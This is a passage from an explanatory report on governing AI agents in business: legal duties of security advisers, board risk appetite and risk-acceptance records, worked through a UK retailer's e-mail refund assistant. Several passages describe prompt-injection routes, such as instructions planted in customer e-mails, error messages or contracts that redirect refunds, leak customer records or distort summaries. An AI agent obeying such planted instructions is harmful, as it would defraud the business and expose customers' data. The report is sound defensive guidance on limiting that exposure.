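The provider has to manage risks throughout the system's life. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, "is judged to be acceptable", but the article does not define the term. In practice the provider makes this judgement because it runs the process, although regulators can challenge it. Article 9 covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a business's loss of £10,000 in false refunds would not count by itself.

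The cybersecurity rules on the European Commission's *Article 15* page require high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change how the systems behave. Where appropriate, this includes measures against inputs designed to make a model err. Instructions hidden in an e-mail would plausibly count as such inputs, though the article doesn't mention prompt injection.

The European Commission's *Article 13* page contains the most useful provision for a business with a secretive supplier. Providers must include in their instructions the level of cybersecurity that they have tested and that users can expect, and any known circumstances that could affect that level. An adviser could use this provision to demand evidence that suppliers can now withhold.

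None of these three articles applies yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but a week before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those that public authorities use must comply by a deadline in 2030.

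Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the deadlines were delayed mainly because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were not ready. So the EU has written a duty to make AI systems secure before anyone has agreed how to measure their security.

Other parts of the Act do apply. Since 2 August 2026, new systems that deal directly with people have had to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. If the retailer sells in the EU, its customers should therefore learn that software is answering their e-mails. But the Act doesn't require anyone to tell the retailer whether one of those e-mails can redirect a refund.

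### McDonald's and the duty to report red flags

In January 2023 a Delaware court held that a company's officers (senior executives), and not only its directors, have a duty of oversight. Officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information about their own area, and must deal with serious warning signs or report them upwards. The case was a shareholder claim against David Fairhurst, formerly head of human resources at McDonald's, who had argued that only directors have this duty. The shareholders alleged that he had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment at the company and had harassed colleagues himself.

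The ruling matters beyond McDonald's because many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. By the same reasoning, a security chief who is an officer could breach this duty by knowingly hiding from the board that attackers were using an AI assistant to steal customer data, even if nobody had asked.

However, the court was only deciding whether the claim could go forward, so it assumed the allegations were true. In March it dismissed the claims against the directors. The claim against Fairhurst then failed too, because the shareholders had not shown that they could sue without first asking the board to sue. An officer is liable under this duty only for acting in bad faith, not for carelessness. An untested detector may not count as a red flag, since the term usually refers to signs of wrongdoing or serious harm. The ruling also concerned an officer, not junior staff or outside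 consultants.

Another Delaware case shows that a board can hear very little about a risk without breaking the law. SolarWinds, an American software company, sold network-management software that Russian state hackers used in 2020 to get into its customers' systems. Shareholders sued the directors, alleging that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity in the two years before the attack became public. The court dismissed the case in 2022 because poor reporting to the board was not evidence of bad faith.

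### SolarWinds and its security chief

In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for misleading investors. The company's website described good security practices, including strong passwords and careful access control. But in an internal presentation in 2018, Brown had described critical assets as in "a very vulnerable state".

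A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024, including one that would have treated cybersecurity controls as part of a company's accounting controls. The judge allowed the fraud claims about the website statement to continue. In November 2025 the SEC permanently dropped the rest of the case, so no court decided whether Brown had misled anyone. The SEC said its decision was a matter of discretion and did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

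The SEC used Brown's internal warnings as evidence, but it objected to the difference between those warnings and what the company told the public, not to their frankness. Some security chiefs took the case as a reason to put less in writing, which is understandable but mostly mistaken. Brown could have reduced the danger by making the public statement match the internal one. The case concerned what a company owes its investors and did not establish any duty to advise a risk owner.

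### Uber and concealment from a regulator

Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, testified to the FTC in November 2016 about an earlier data breach. Ten days later, he learned that hackers had taken more data, including records of about 57 million riders and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws. The hackers signed agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data, and the FTC did not learn of the second breach for a year.

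A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a serious crime. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

Evidence at the trial indicated that Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive at the time, knew about the payment. A security professional who informs the boss can therefore still commit a crime by helping to hide something from a regulator. But Sullivan's case has little bearing on ordinary advice. The jury did not convict him for failing to prevent the breach, overestimating a control or giving the board a poor risk rating. An adviser who honestly underestimates how many e-mails a detector will miss has not engaged in that kind of concealment.

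### Which duties the retailer's adviser has

The retailer sells household goods from the UK. Most of the rules above don't cover its refund assistant, as the table shows.

| Rule | Would it apply to the retailer's assistant? |
|---|---|
| 23 NYCRR 500.4 | No, unless the retailer holds a New York financial licence |
| FTC Safeguards Rule | Only if it operates in the US as a financial business, for example by issuing its own credit card |
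| NIS2, Article 20 | Probably not, although an online marketplace for other sellers in the EU could fall under it |
| DORA, Articles 5 and 13 | No, because the retailer is not a financial firm |
| AI Act, Articles 9, 13 and 15 | No, even after 2027, because customer refunds are not a high-risk use |
| UK Cyber Governance Code | Only if the board chooses to follow it |

None of these rules legally requires anyone to advise the retailer about weak AI controls, but more general law covers some of the gap. In the UK, a consultant must normally use reasonable care and skill. Courts can also award damages for careless advice when an expert takes responsibility for it and a client reasonably relies on it. The House of Lords established this in 1963 in *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, a case about a bank's careless reference for a company that later collapsed. The bank escaped liability because it had given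 the reference "without responsibility". Consultants' contracts often contain similar wording, although UK law now limits unreasonable disclaimers.

Suppose a consultant knows that only the seller has tested the detector and still writes "Guardrails in place. No objection to launch." The consultant has committed a moral wrong by misleading someone who relied on the advice. CIISec could impose professional discipline on a member, but a consultant who belongs to no professional body faces no such penalty. The retailer might recover damages in court if it could prove that the careless advice caused it to lose money. If no attack ever succeeds, the retailer has no loss to recover, although the moral wrong is the same. An employee who wrote the same note would be more likely to be dismissed than sued for damages.

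American law states the duty of employees in more general terms. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US case law, says that people acting on another's behalf should make reasonable efforts to pass on facts they know the other would want, unless doing so would breach a stronger duty to someone else. This is close to the argument from reliance. The duty applies even when a board never asked for the information, and the exception covers a consultant who would have to reveal another client's secret.

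Data protection law probably gives the retailer's adviser the strongest legal footing. Under the UK General Data Protection Regulation, a company must assess the effects before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people. An AI agent that reads customers' e-mails and order records may well meet that test. If the company has a data protection officer, it must seek that officer's advice on the assessment. If the risk would still be high after the planned controls, the company must consult the regulator before it starts. These rules protect the customers' addresses but not the retailer's money, and they don't explain how to judge an untested detector.

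## Risk appetite when controls are immature

Data protection law may oblige the retailer to assess the danger to its customers, but the board has to decide for itself how much money it is willing to lose to fraudsters. Boards usually record such decisions in a risk appetite statement, and managers then compare their plans with it. This works well when managers can estimate the risk of each plan. Nobody at the retailer knows how many attacks the e-mail detector will stop, so the board has to choose limits that don't depend on that number.

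### Appetite, tolerance and capacity

Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk an organisation is willing to take to achieve its aims. Risk tolerance is the set of measurable limits on a particular risk. Risk capacity is the largest loss the organisation could survive. An organisation's leaders choose its appetite and tolerance, but its capacity depends on its finances.

Suppose the retailer would have to close if it lost more than £400,000 in a year. Its board is willing to lose up to £100,000 a year across all its AI projects, and it limits refund losses through the assistant to £50,000 a year. (These figures are invented.) One year, employees are slow to switch the assistant off after five successful attacks, as the rule requires, and fraudsters take £60,000.

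| | The retailer's figure | What a £60,000 loss means |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | £400,000 a year | The retailer survives easily |
| Appetite | £100,000 a year for all AI projects | The board was willing to lose this much, provided its other AI projects lost no more than £40,000 |
| Tolerance | £50,000 a year for the refund assistant | The assistant has broken its limit, and somebody must act |

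The main standards bodies define risk appetite in similar ways. According to CMSWire, ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, defines it as the "amount and type of risk that an organization is willing to pursue or retain". According to SSF LLP, which quotes the 2020 guidance from COSO, an American committee of accounting and auditing bodies, COSO adds that the organisation accepts the risk "in pursuit of value".

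ISO defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear the risk that remains after it has taken steps to reduce it, while COSO defines it as the range of results an organisation will accept while pursuing a goal. Proformative (2015) explains COSO's definition with two ways of running a factory. One almost certainly produces 100 to 110 units an hour, and the other 75 to 300. A manager who prefers the steadier method has the lower tolerance, even though the other method might produce nearly three times as much.

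US government guidance is close to COSO's. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) defines tolerance as "the acceptable level of variance in performance relative to the achievement of objectives". Under this guide, a tolerance statement must be more specific than the appetite statement behind it and must stay within it. ISO's definitions don't specify whether appetite or tolerance is larger, so a manager who follows ISO could describe the retailer as willing to risk £50,000 but ready to bear £100,000, which reverses the order in the table.

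Capacity gets less attention, although PECB, a certification company, says an appetite statement should address it. Hillson (2012), in *How much risk is too much risk?*, complained that even appetite had no accepted definition. The retailer can't settle the definitions, but its board and adviser should at least use the same ones. Otherwise, "our tolerance is £50,000" could mean the loss the board expects, the most it will allow, or the most the company could survive.

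### Why a limit on likelihood may give no guidance

Suppose the board writes that there must be less than a 5% chance in any year of an attacker obtaining a refund through the assistant. The retailer's own estimate of that chance runs from 1% to almost 100%. If the head of customer service claims that the assistant meets the limit and the finance director disagrees, they can't tell from the evidence who is right.

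The general argument is:

1. An appetite statement guides action only if somebody can compare the company's exposure with it.
2. That comparison needs an estimate of the residual risk.
3. When controls are immature, the estimate is too wide to compare with anything.
4. So a limit on likelihood gives no guidance about a system that depends on such controls.

Official guidance supports the claim that a company has to compare its exposure with a limit. Quinn and colleagues tell security staff to do this for each risk. The company may accept exposure that is within tolerance. Otherwise, it can add controls, share the risk (by buying insurance, for instance), ask its leaders to reconsider the limit, or give up the activity. In its guidance, the UK Government likewise tells departments to compare the likelihood and severity of each AI risk with their risk appetite before deciding how to respond.

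However, people can act on some statements without estimating a risk. In one of NIST's examples, a university accepts that students will lose some laptops but has no appetite for losing sensitive data. Its tolerance statement allows up to 10% of the laptops to go missing, but only if the university bans storing sensitive information on them. In another, a government agency must patch critical flaws in its most important systems within 14 days. A manager can check whether the ban exists and whether the patches were on time without knowing how likely a theft or an attack is. A company therefore has to estimate its exposure only if it sets a limit on the risk itself, which it can avoid by limiting what people and systems may do.

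Comparing a risk with the board's limit does not always require an estimate, because knowing the maximum loss is sometimes enough. If an AI assistant's refund losses cannot exceed £50,000 a year, they stay within the board's £50,000 limit however many attacks the detector stops.

Whether an estimate is too wide to be useful depends on the board's limit. A range from 1% to almost 100% can't show whether a risk is within a 5% limit, but it would show that the risk was too high if the limit were 0.5%. Testing can narrow the range, and the UK Government recommends trials and expert judgement because AI projects lack historical data. But showing that a chance is small takes a lot of testing. In the earlier example, 20 skilled testers all failed, which let the retailer lower its upper estimate of each attacker's chance of success from 60% to 14%. If 20 attackers a year act independently, the chance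 that at least one succeeds could still be as high as 95%. To be equally confident that this yearly chance was below 5%, the retailer would need nearly 1,200 testers to try and all fail.

The conclusion is therefore right for strict limits on likelihood, which boards tend to want. Such a limit can still rule out a very weak system. For instance, the retailer could reject an assistant that relied for protection on one of the three open-weight models that Google DeepMind's attacking agents beat in 99 of 100 scenarios. But the retailer can't use the limit to show that a better system is good enough.

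The board could loosen the limit, since Quinn and colleagues allow leaders to reconsider a tolerance that no control can meet. But nobody at the retailer knows how far to loosen it, and a project team that wants to launch will propose whatever figure allows the launch.

### What to limit instead

The board can refuse the use altogether, limit how much damage the system could do, or limit how much uncertainty it will accept.

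Refusing to use an AI system is a rule that is easy to state and check. It is the right answer when the worst credible case exceeds the loss the company can bear, because a company should not risk its survival on a guess. Quinn and colleagues hold that a company must avoid an unacceptable risk that it cannot treat at reasonable cost, although they expect this to be rare. But refusal also gives up the system's benefits and leaves the risks of the current process in place.

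Limiting exposure means deciding which data the system may read, what it may do, how much money it may move, and whether people can undo its actions. Ordinary software can enforce most of these limits, so they do not depend on the detector. Some harms, such as a leaked address, are harder to limit this way than a wrong payment.

Requiring the top of any estimated range to be no more than ten times the bottom would be a bad way to limit uncertainty. The assistant's average losses could be anywhere from £100 to £50,000 a year, a range that would break this rule even though the board can afford every figure in it. An adviser could also satisfy the rule by giving a falsely narrow range.

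A better risk appetite statement limits how much the company relies on untested protection. The board could require everyone to treat a detector as absent unless skilled outsiders have tested it with adaptive attacks since the model last changed. This gives suppliers a reason to pay for independent tests. However, somebody has to judge whether the testers were good enough, and each new model needs new tests, which a small company may be unable to afford.

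The retailer should set exposure limits first because they require the least knowledge. The rule about untested controls matters most for harms that the retailer cannot cap or undo. The retailer should reserve refusal for systems whose worst case would still be intolerable.

### A vague statement and a usable one

The UK Government gives departments sample wording for five levels of risk appetite, from "averse" to "eager", and its security examples include prompt injection. A "cautious" department accepts limited risks of this kind to support business needs, while an "open" department shows "cautious acceptance" of the same risks, both with appropriate security measures. This wording is too vague to settle whether an assistant may pay refunds, or to tell the two levels apart. Departments are supposed to adapt and replace the samples, and the government warns in the same guidance that teams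 without clear, measurable levels will run into obstacles that eventually stifle innovation.

According to CMSWire, COSO wants an appetite statement to have tolerances that put it into practice, to help managers decide, and to be specific enough to monitor. A retailer that borrowed the government's style would fail on all of these:

> We have a low appetite for AI security risk. We accept limited prompt injection risk where appropriate controls are in place and the benefits justify it.

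No manager could ever break this rule, because any control can pass for appropriate. A usable statement might read:

> We want AI to speed up customer service and will accept some fraud losses to achieve this. An AI agent that reads messages from outside the company may act without an employee's approval only if:
>
> - fraud through it can cost us no more than £50,000 a year, even if every detector fails;
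> - it can open only the records of the customer whose message it is handling;
> - employees can stop any payment for 24 hours; and
> - it cannot change its own permissions, limits or logs.
>
> Ordinary software must enforce these conditions wherever it can, and employees must check the rest twice a week. We test all four before launch and after every change. An agent that does not meet all four conditions may only prepare drafts. The board reviews this statement every six months and after any successful attack.

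The usable statement contains no probabilities, so the head of customer service can check whether the assistant complies without knowing how well the detector works. It also begins with what the company hopes to gain, because without a gain there would be no reason to accept any loss. It doesn't cover everything, such as whether the assistant is rude to customers, so the board would need another rule for that.

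COSO advises that risk appetite should be flexible enough to adapt to changing conditions, and AI changes quickly. Regular reviews let a business adjust its appetite, and they also make it harder for a project team to get a limit raised in the week before a launch.

### Do security chiefs and boards agree?

In a survey by the software company Okta, 31% of security executives said they were fully aligned with their board and top management on how much AI risk was acceptable. In the US, the figure was 12%. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) covers 306 people in six countries, most or all of them in charge of security policy or incident response. Okta finalized the data in June.

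The American figure is weak evidence. Only 14.1% of the sample, or about 43 people, were in the US, so 12% means about five of them. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share could be from about 5% to 24%. The overall figure is more reliable, but someone who agreed with the board on nearly everything might not have chosen "fully aligned". Okta also benefits when companies think they have a problem with governing agents, because it sells products that control which people and AI agents can get into a company's systems. It recommends one of these products in the report.

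Cybersecurity Dive attributes part of the disagreement to executives who see AI security controls as an obstacle to growth. Okta asked security chiefs, rather than those executives, what boards thought, and 46% believed their board saw AI security as helping the business. In the US, where the fewest felt fully aligned, 54% believed this. So a board can apparently value security and still disagree with its security chief about how much risk to take.

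Vague appetite statements may be one cause, because two people can both agree to "cautious" and mean different things. The survey did not test this, but a company easily can by asking each director and the security chief, separately, whether the refund assistant should launch under the current statement. If their answers differ, the statement needs clearer wording.

Okta also found that only 26% of organisations could cut off a misbehaving agent's access within minutes, and that 5% could not identify or stop one at all. This is a good reason to limit how fast an agent can do damage, rather than rely on people to switch it off. If the retailer's assistant is limited to looking up 200 orders an hour, a four-hour delay exposes at most 800 more customers.

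### What official advice permits

David C advises against using language models where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, but he leaves each business to decide what it can tolerate. A business can apply his test without estimating a probability by asking whether it could tolerate the worst an attacker could do with the agent's tools.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies are stricter about agents and would confine them to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They advise organisations to start with small, clearly defined tasks and to expand an agent's access and independence gradually. Until security practices, testing methods and standards mature, they say, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and should put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. The agencies also suggest considering alternatives, including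 dropping a low-value repetitive task. The retailer, for example, might find that it could automatically refund every broken item under £10 without AI.

The agencies do not define "low-risk" or "non-sensitive", and their guidance supports two readings. Under the strict reading, the task itself must be harmless. This fits the agencies' desire for safeguards that stop an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving on to riskier ones. Under the lenient reading, a task counts as low-risk if limits keep the possible damage small. The agencies' recommendations of human approval for high-impact actions and temporary credentials for privileged ones fit this reading, because they would have little purpose if agents never took such actions.

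On the strict reading, the refund assistant is not allowed, because it pays out money and reads customers' names and addresses. If it only prepared drafts, it would no longer make payments but would still have access to customer records. On the lenient reading, it might be allowed with tight limits. The guidance is advisory, so the retailer may go further than the agencies recommend, but the adviser should tell the board plainly that the retailer is doing so.

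NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in 2023, leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance. This is sensible for a guide that hospitals, banks and retailers might all use, but it gives a board no help in choosing a figure.

David C looks at the worst consequence and the agencies look at the task, but both would approve a system that can do little harm and reject one that could do a great deal. They differ over systems in between, like the refund assistant, where a business can limit the harm if it makes the effort.

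### The case against caution

Security reports rarely show how much caution costs. If the assistant would save the retailer £200,000 a year in wages, and fraud through it could cost no more than £50,000, then waiting a year for better controls would cost at least £150,000. The *Risk Appetite Explained Guide* from Airmic, a British association of risk managers, recommends considering risk appetite explicitly when comparing the possible outcomes of different options. Carrying on without AI is one of those options, so the comparison should include its costs. ISACA also points out that risk aversion can affect a company's success as much as risk can.

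Estimates for the whole economy are less reliable. Microsoft's *Rise in 'Shadow AI' tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* reports that AI tools save UK employees about 12 billion hours a year, worth £207 billion. That would be nearly a full working day a week for every UK worker, including those whose jobs make little use of AI, and Microsoft sells such tools. But the argument against caution holds even if the savings are smaller, as long as a company saves more than it stands to lose.

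A retailer loses more by waiting when it has competitors. If a rival refunds a broken kettle within a minute and the retailer takes three days, some customers will leave, and no log will record the reason. Quinn and colleagues remind security staff that private companies take risks to grow and to gain an advantage over others. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), another NIST guide, lists failing to pursue an opportunity among the risks that a company should identify.

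Controls also mature through use. If every business waits for a long record of how often injection filters fail, nobody will produce one. Companies that start early, with small sums at stake, learn things a laboratory test would miss. They are also better prepared to use the next generation of systems safely.

The UK's NCSC defines "shadow AI" as the use of AI outside an organisation's approved systems and processes, according to Professional Security's *NCSC on 'Shadow AI'*. Microsoft found that 71% of UK employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work and that 51% did so every week. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) gives a figure of 27% for government professionals. DNV's *The Shadow AI Catch-22* cites a December 2025 Nuffield Trust survey in which 28% of GPs used AI in clinical practice, including 11% who used public tools and 4% who combined public tools with their employer's.

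On this view, a company that refuses AI still faces the risk, because its employees will use dozens of tools that its security team has never heard of instead of one that the team can inspect. An employee who pastes a customer's complaint into a free chatbot may be giving the customer's address to a company that stores it or uses it to improve its product. In September 2026 the NCSC warned that where security policies cannot meet business needs, employees will probably keep adopting new AI services before anyone has assessed them (reported in ITPro's *You cannot manage what you do not know*). David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, said that organisations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*). The NCSC advises organisations to talk openly with staff about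 the tools they want, and to aim to reduce unapproved use rather than eliminate it.

This argument defeats a general policy of saying no, but it is a weaker reason to approve any particular system. The surveys show that unapproved use is common, but not that refusals cause it. Okta found the most extensive unapproved use among organisations that had no formal policies for AI agents, at 25% compared with 13% overall. Those organisations were also more likely than average to put innovation ahead of security, so excessive caution was probably not their main problem. Some employees hide their use of AI for other reasons, which an approved tool won't remove by itself. The Australian Government's *Manage unapproved AI use* explains that people may see it as cheating or fear looking lazy.

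The argument also depends on how easily employees can find a substitute. Anyone can summarise a report with a free chatbot, but an employee can't use one to pay 500 refunds overnight unless they can connect it to the payment system. Unlike a ban, limits in the payment system also constrain an agent that somebody connects without asking.

A gain of £150,000 is a good reason for the board to risk the retailer's own £50,000, but a much weaker reason to risk 2,000 customers' addresses. The board should therefore limit access to customer records more tightly than the money alone would justify.

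### Three systems at the retailer

Suppose the retailer also wants an *internal summariser*, which condenses reports, contracts and meeting notes for employees. It has no tools, so it isn't an agent. Employees can use it only on documents they may already open, and it produces plain text without links or images, which closes the route that EchoLeak used to send data out. A supplier could still hide text in a contract that makes the summary leave out a penalty clause. If the retailer requires somebody to read every contract before signing it, the board can approve the summariser without knowing how often hidden text would distort its summaries. The case against caution is strongest here, because employees who can't use an approved summariser will easily find another.

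Under the usable statement, the *refund assistant* may open only the records of the customer whose e-mail it is handling. If the mail server authenticates the sender and ordinary software enforces the restriction, an attacker can no longer use one e-mail to extract 2,000 customers' details. That risk was a large part of the reason for limiting the assistant to drafts until outsiders had tested it. If the retailer can also hold payments for a day and keep yearly losses below £50,000, the board can reasonably let the assistant pay refunds to the original card. If the supplier can't build these limits, the assistant should continue to prepare only drafts, and the restriction on records should still apply.

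The IT team would like an *agent with administrator rights* to install updates, create accounts and repair faults overnight on every computer the retailer owns. Such an agent reads error messages and support requests, and an attacker can plant instructions in either. Administrator rights let their holder change almost anything, including the limits on the agent, the logs of what it did and the backups that would undo the damage. The board should refuse this version because, in the worst case, an attacker could lock every system and delete every copy of the data, which might cost more than the £400,000 loss the retailer can survive.

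The IT team has a fair point, however, because slow updates leave known holes open. The retailer could use a much narrower agent that installs only updates signed by the software's maker, on ten computers at a time, with credentials that expire when the job ends. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend such temporary credentials and the ability to return to an earlier version. Backups and logs would be kept on machines the agent cannot reach, and employees would still create accounts and change permissions. If a supplier insists that its agent needs full administrator rights, a low attack success rate should not change the board's mind, because no affordable amount of testing could show that the chance of losing the company is small enough.

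## Who may accept the remaining risk, and on what terms

Even if the refund assistant stays within the limits in the board's appetite statement, some risk remains, and somebody has to decide whether the retailer will bear it. Risk acceptance is a risk owner's decision to go ahead with a particular residual risk.

The board sets risk appetite in advance, partly for systems nobody has proposed yet. A risk acceptance covers one system and is based on the evidence available at the time. Even if the assistant met all the board's conditions, the head of customer service could still decline to launch it, perhaps because the expected savings have shrunk.

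A company accepts a risk when somebody who knows about it chooses to bear it. This can look just like ignoring the risk, since in both cases nobody adds another control. If the company can't establish who decided, when, and what they knew, it has probably ignored the risk.

UK Government guidance describes acceptance as acknowledging a risk and taking no further action to reduce it. Transfer is a separate option in which a third party takes on some or all of the liability. A company that transfers a risk still has to accept whatever the contract or insurance policy leaves out.

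### Five conditions for a valid acceptance

An acceptance is valid if the decider had authority, was informed, could have chosen otherwise, recorded the reasons and set an end date.

The person who accepts the risk needs authority over the possible loss as well as the project, because people who gain from a launch and lose nothing if it goes wrong tend to accept too much risk. Suppose the retailer's IT project manager, whose bonus depends on launching by March, signs the acceptance. Stolen refunds come out of the customer service budget, so the project manager has risked another department's money. When a loss could fall on two departments, a manager in charge of both should make the decision.

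Small accepted risks also add up, so somebody has to keep a running total. If three managers each accept possible AI losses of £40,000 a year, they have together accepted £120,000, which is more than the £100,000 the board was willing to lose.

The person who accepts the remaining risk must have received and understood informed risk advice. This often doesn't happen when their signature is one of many on a long approval form. A head of customer service, for example, may agree to "residual risk: medium" without knowing what it means.

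If the person who signs off on a risk could not have refused it, the signature only settles who takes the blame. NCSC-IE's *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* recommends that organisations set readiness criteria before testing a system and obtain formal sign-off against them before deployment. Setting the criteria first stops a team from choosing a pass mark it already knows the system has reached. The retailer should also keep enough of its refund team to take the work back, or the head of customer service won't be able to switch the assistant off.

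If the risk owner records their reasons, a later reader can work out which assumption failed. "The business accepts the risk" gives no reasons, and a record written after an attack is worth little. Some managers fear that a lawyer will use the record against them, and one could, but a careful risk owner who kept no record will struggle to prove that they were careful.

A risk acceptance needs an end date because the evidence behind it becomes outdated. Companies often grant a three-month exception and then renew it by e-mail for years. The retailer can prevent this by having the assistant go back to preparing drafts on the end date unless an authorised person signs again.

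A small firm can meet these conditions with half a page of writing. If one director owns the company and makes all its decisions, that director clearly has authority over its money.

### Why immature controls need short terms

The UK Government warns that AI systems change throughout their lives, so there is no "final version" to validate. Attackers change too, as the Google DeepMind tests showed.

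Suppose there is a 10% chance each month of a change that would undermine the acceptance without the retailer noticing. The chance that no such change has happened is 73% (0.9³) after three months, but only 28% (0.9¹²) after a year. For a control like the refund cap, the monthly chance might be 0.1%, which leaves a 99% chance that the acceptance is still sound after a year. Risk acceptances for immature controls therefore need shorter terms, but weekly renewals would be too frequent because people would soon sign them without reading.

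The end date is a defence against changes that nobody notices. For changes that somebody should notice, the retailer can name triggers in advance.

| Trigger | Who should notice | What the retailer does |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version | The supplier, if its contract requires it to give notice | Tests every limit again before the new version pays refunds |
| A new tool or permission | The IT team | Makes a new decision, because the old acceptance does not cover it |
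| A published attack on the same model or a similar assistant | The adviser | Tries the attack on a test copy within a week |
| A successful attack or a near miss | The employees who check refunds | Stops payments until it knows how the attack worked |

NCSC-IE also recommends retesting after major patches and after changes to the system prompt, which contains the business's own instructions to the model. In one of its worked examples, a government department chooses an open-source model and records what would make it switch to another. Businesses do better to agree on these triggers before launch, because afterwards everyone involved has a reason to believe that a new attack doesn't concern them.

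### An acceptance record for the refund assistant

Suppose the supplier has built the limits that the board requires. The retailer's record might read:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | The assistant may pay refunds to the card that paid for the order, from 12 January to 12 April 2027. |
| Risk to the company | Refund fraud of up to £50,000, even if the detector stops nothing. |
| Risk to customers | Someone who has taken over a customer's e-mail account could obtain that customer's address and order history. We don't know how likely this is. |
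| Evidence | We tested the refund cap, daily halt, 24-hour hold and restriction on records on 8 January. Only its seller has tested the detector, so we gave it no weight. |
| Alternatives | Drafts for employees to approve, or no assistant. |
| Reasons | It should save about £200,000 a year in wages, and customers will get faster answers. |
| Conditions | Employees check refunds twice a week and switch the assistant off after five successful attacks. If a customer's refund goes to someone else, we pay the customer again within two days. |
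| Not accepted | Any leak of records belonging to a customer other than the sender. If one happens, we switch the assistant off at once. |
| Accepted by | The head of customer service for refund losses, and the managing director for risks to customers, after advice from the data protection officer. |
| Adviser's view | Agrees, as long as all the limits stay in place. |
| End | 12 April 2027, or earlier if a trigger requires it. Unless both people sign again, the assistant may only prepare drafts. |

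The adviser's view is recorded, but the adviser does not accept the risk. NCSC-IE likewise states that its guidelines are not "risk acceptance" and that organisations remain solely responsible for their decisions.

### Can a business accept a risk for its customers?

The managing director must sign for risks to customers because customers such as Ann would bear the harm and have not consented to it. But if only the person who bears a risk can accept it, the managing director cannot validly accept these risks for customers.

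That principle would forbid too much. A delivery van puts every pedestrian on its route at some risk, and nobody asks for their consent. The retailer already shares Ann's address with employees and couriers. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a less strict test, under which exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The van passes because pedestrians benefit from deliveries too. The assistant passes less easily, because Ann gets a faster answer while the retailer keeps most of the savings. The added risk to her must therefore be very small.

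Relying on data protection law may leave some customers without a claim after a leak. The law sets a minimum standard and can give customers a claim when a company breaks it, but a company can take every precaution the law requires and still suffer a leak.

Compensation works well for a refund sent to the wrong card, because the retailer can pay again, but it works badly for a leaked address. Ann might not be able to prove that a fraudster got her details from the retailer, and money is little help to a customer who is hiding from a violent former partner.

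Notice lets customers choose, but few will read a line in a privacy policy. The assistant's first reply could instead offer to pass the request to an employee. The assistant may already have opened the customer's record by then, so the retailer also needs to let customers opt out in advance and to use software that blocks the assistant from opening the records of those who do.

Refusing to use the assistant protects customers from it completely, but leaves them exposed to employees' mistakes.

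Limiting the assistant to the sender's own records does more for customers than notifying or compensating them. The retailer should also add an opt-out, promise to replace lost refunds, and bar the assistant from the records of anyone who has asked for extra protection. If grave and irreversible harm to outsiders were still realistically possible, the retailer should refuse the use, however much money it would save. The UK Government also tells teams to consider whether people can challenge an AI system's output and get redress.

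### What AI suppliers' contracts leave with the customer

The standard terms of Anthropic and OpenAI give the retailer little reason to expect that the developer of the underlying model will pay if a prompt injection succeeds. Their liability clauses do not mention prompt injection, so the general rules apply.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* offer the service "as is" and make the customer responsible for judging where a person should review the output. Anthropic promises to defend customers against claims that its service infringes intellectual property, but not against claims over stolen refunds or leaked addresses. For other claims, it excludes losses such as lost profits and data, and limits its liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the retailer pays £6,000 a year for the model, it could recover at most £6,000, and only if Anthropic were liable.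 For products still in trial, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit liability to $1,000 or the year's fees, whichever is lower.

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement has a similar 12-month limit, with exceptions such as gross negligence. It also requires customers to cover OpenAI's costs when third parties bring claims related to applications the customers have built. If Ann sued OpenAI over a leak through the refund assistant, the retailer might have to pay OpenAI's legal fees and any damages. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, also make customers responsible for the actions that OpenAI's own agent products take on their behalf, including purchases and payments, and require customers to provide suitable oversight.

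One argument for such terms is that a model developer doesn't know which tools each customer will connect and can't cap the retailer's refunds. The UK Government recommends transferring a risk to whoever is best placed to manage it, and the retailer or the supplier that built the assistant is best placed to cap refunds. But only the developer can train the underlying model to resist injections, and under these terms it pays for little of the damage if the training fails.

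The assistant's supplier may be more willing to negotiate. The retailer could ask it for notice of every model change and for a payment of up to £50,000 if a limit it promised to build does not work. Both sides can check whether a limit works, so this promise would be easier to enforce than one about the detector. A small supplier might still be unable to pay.

### How insurers have responded

Many older insurance policies do not mention AI. They may still cover a loss involving AI if they insure that kind of loss and do not exclude it. Insurers call this "silent" cover. Since 2025, insurers have started to exclude some of these losses and to sell separate cover for others.

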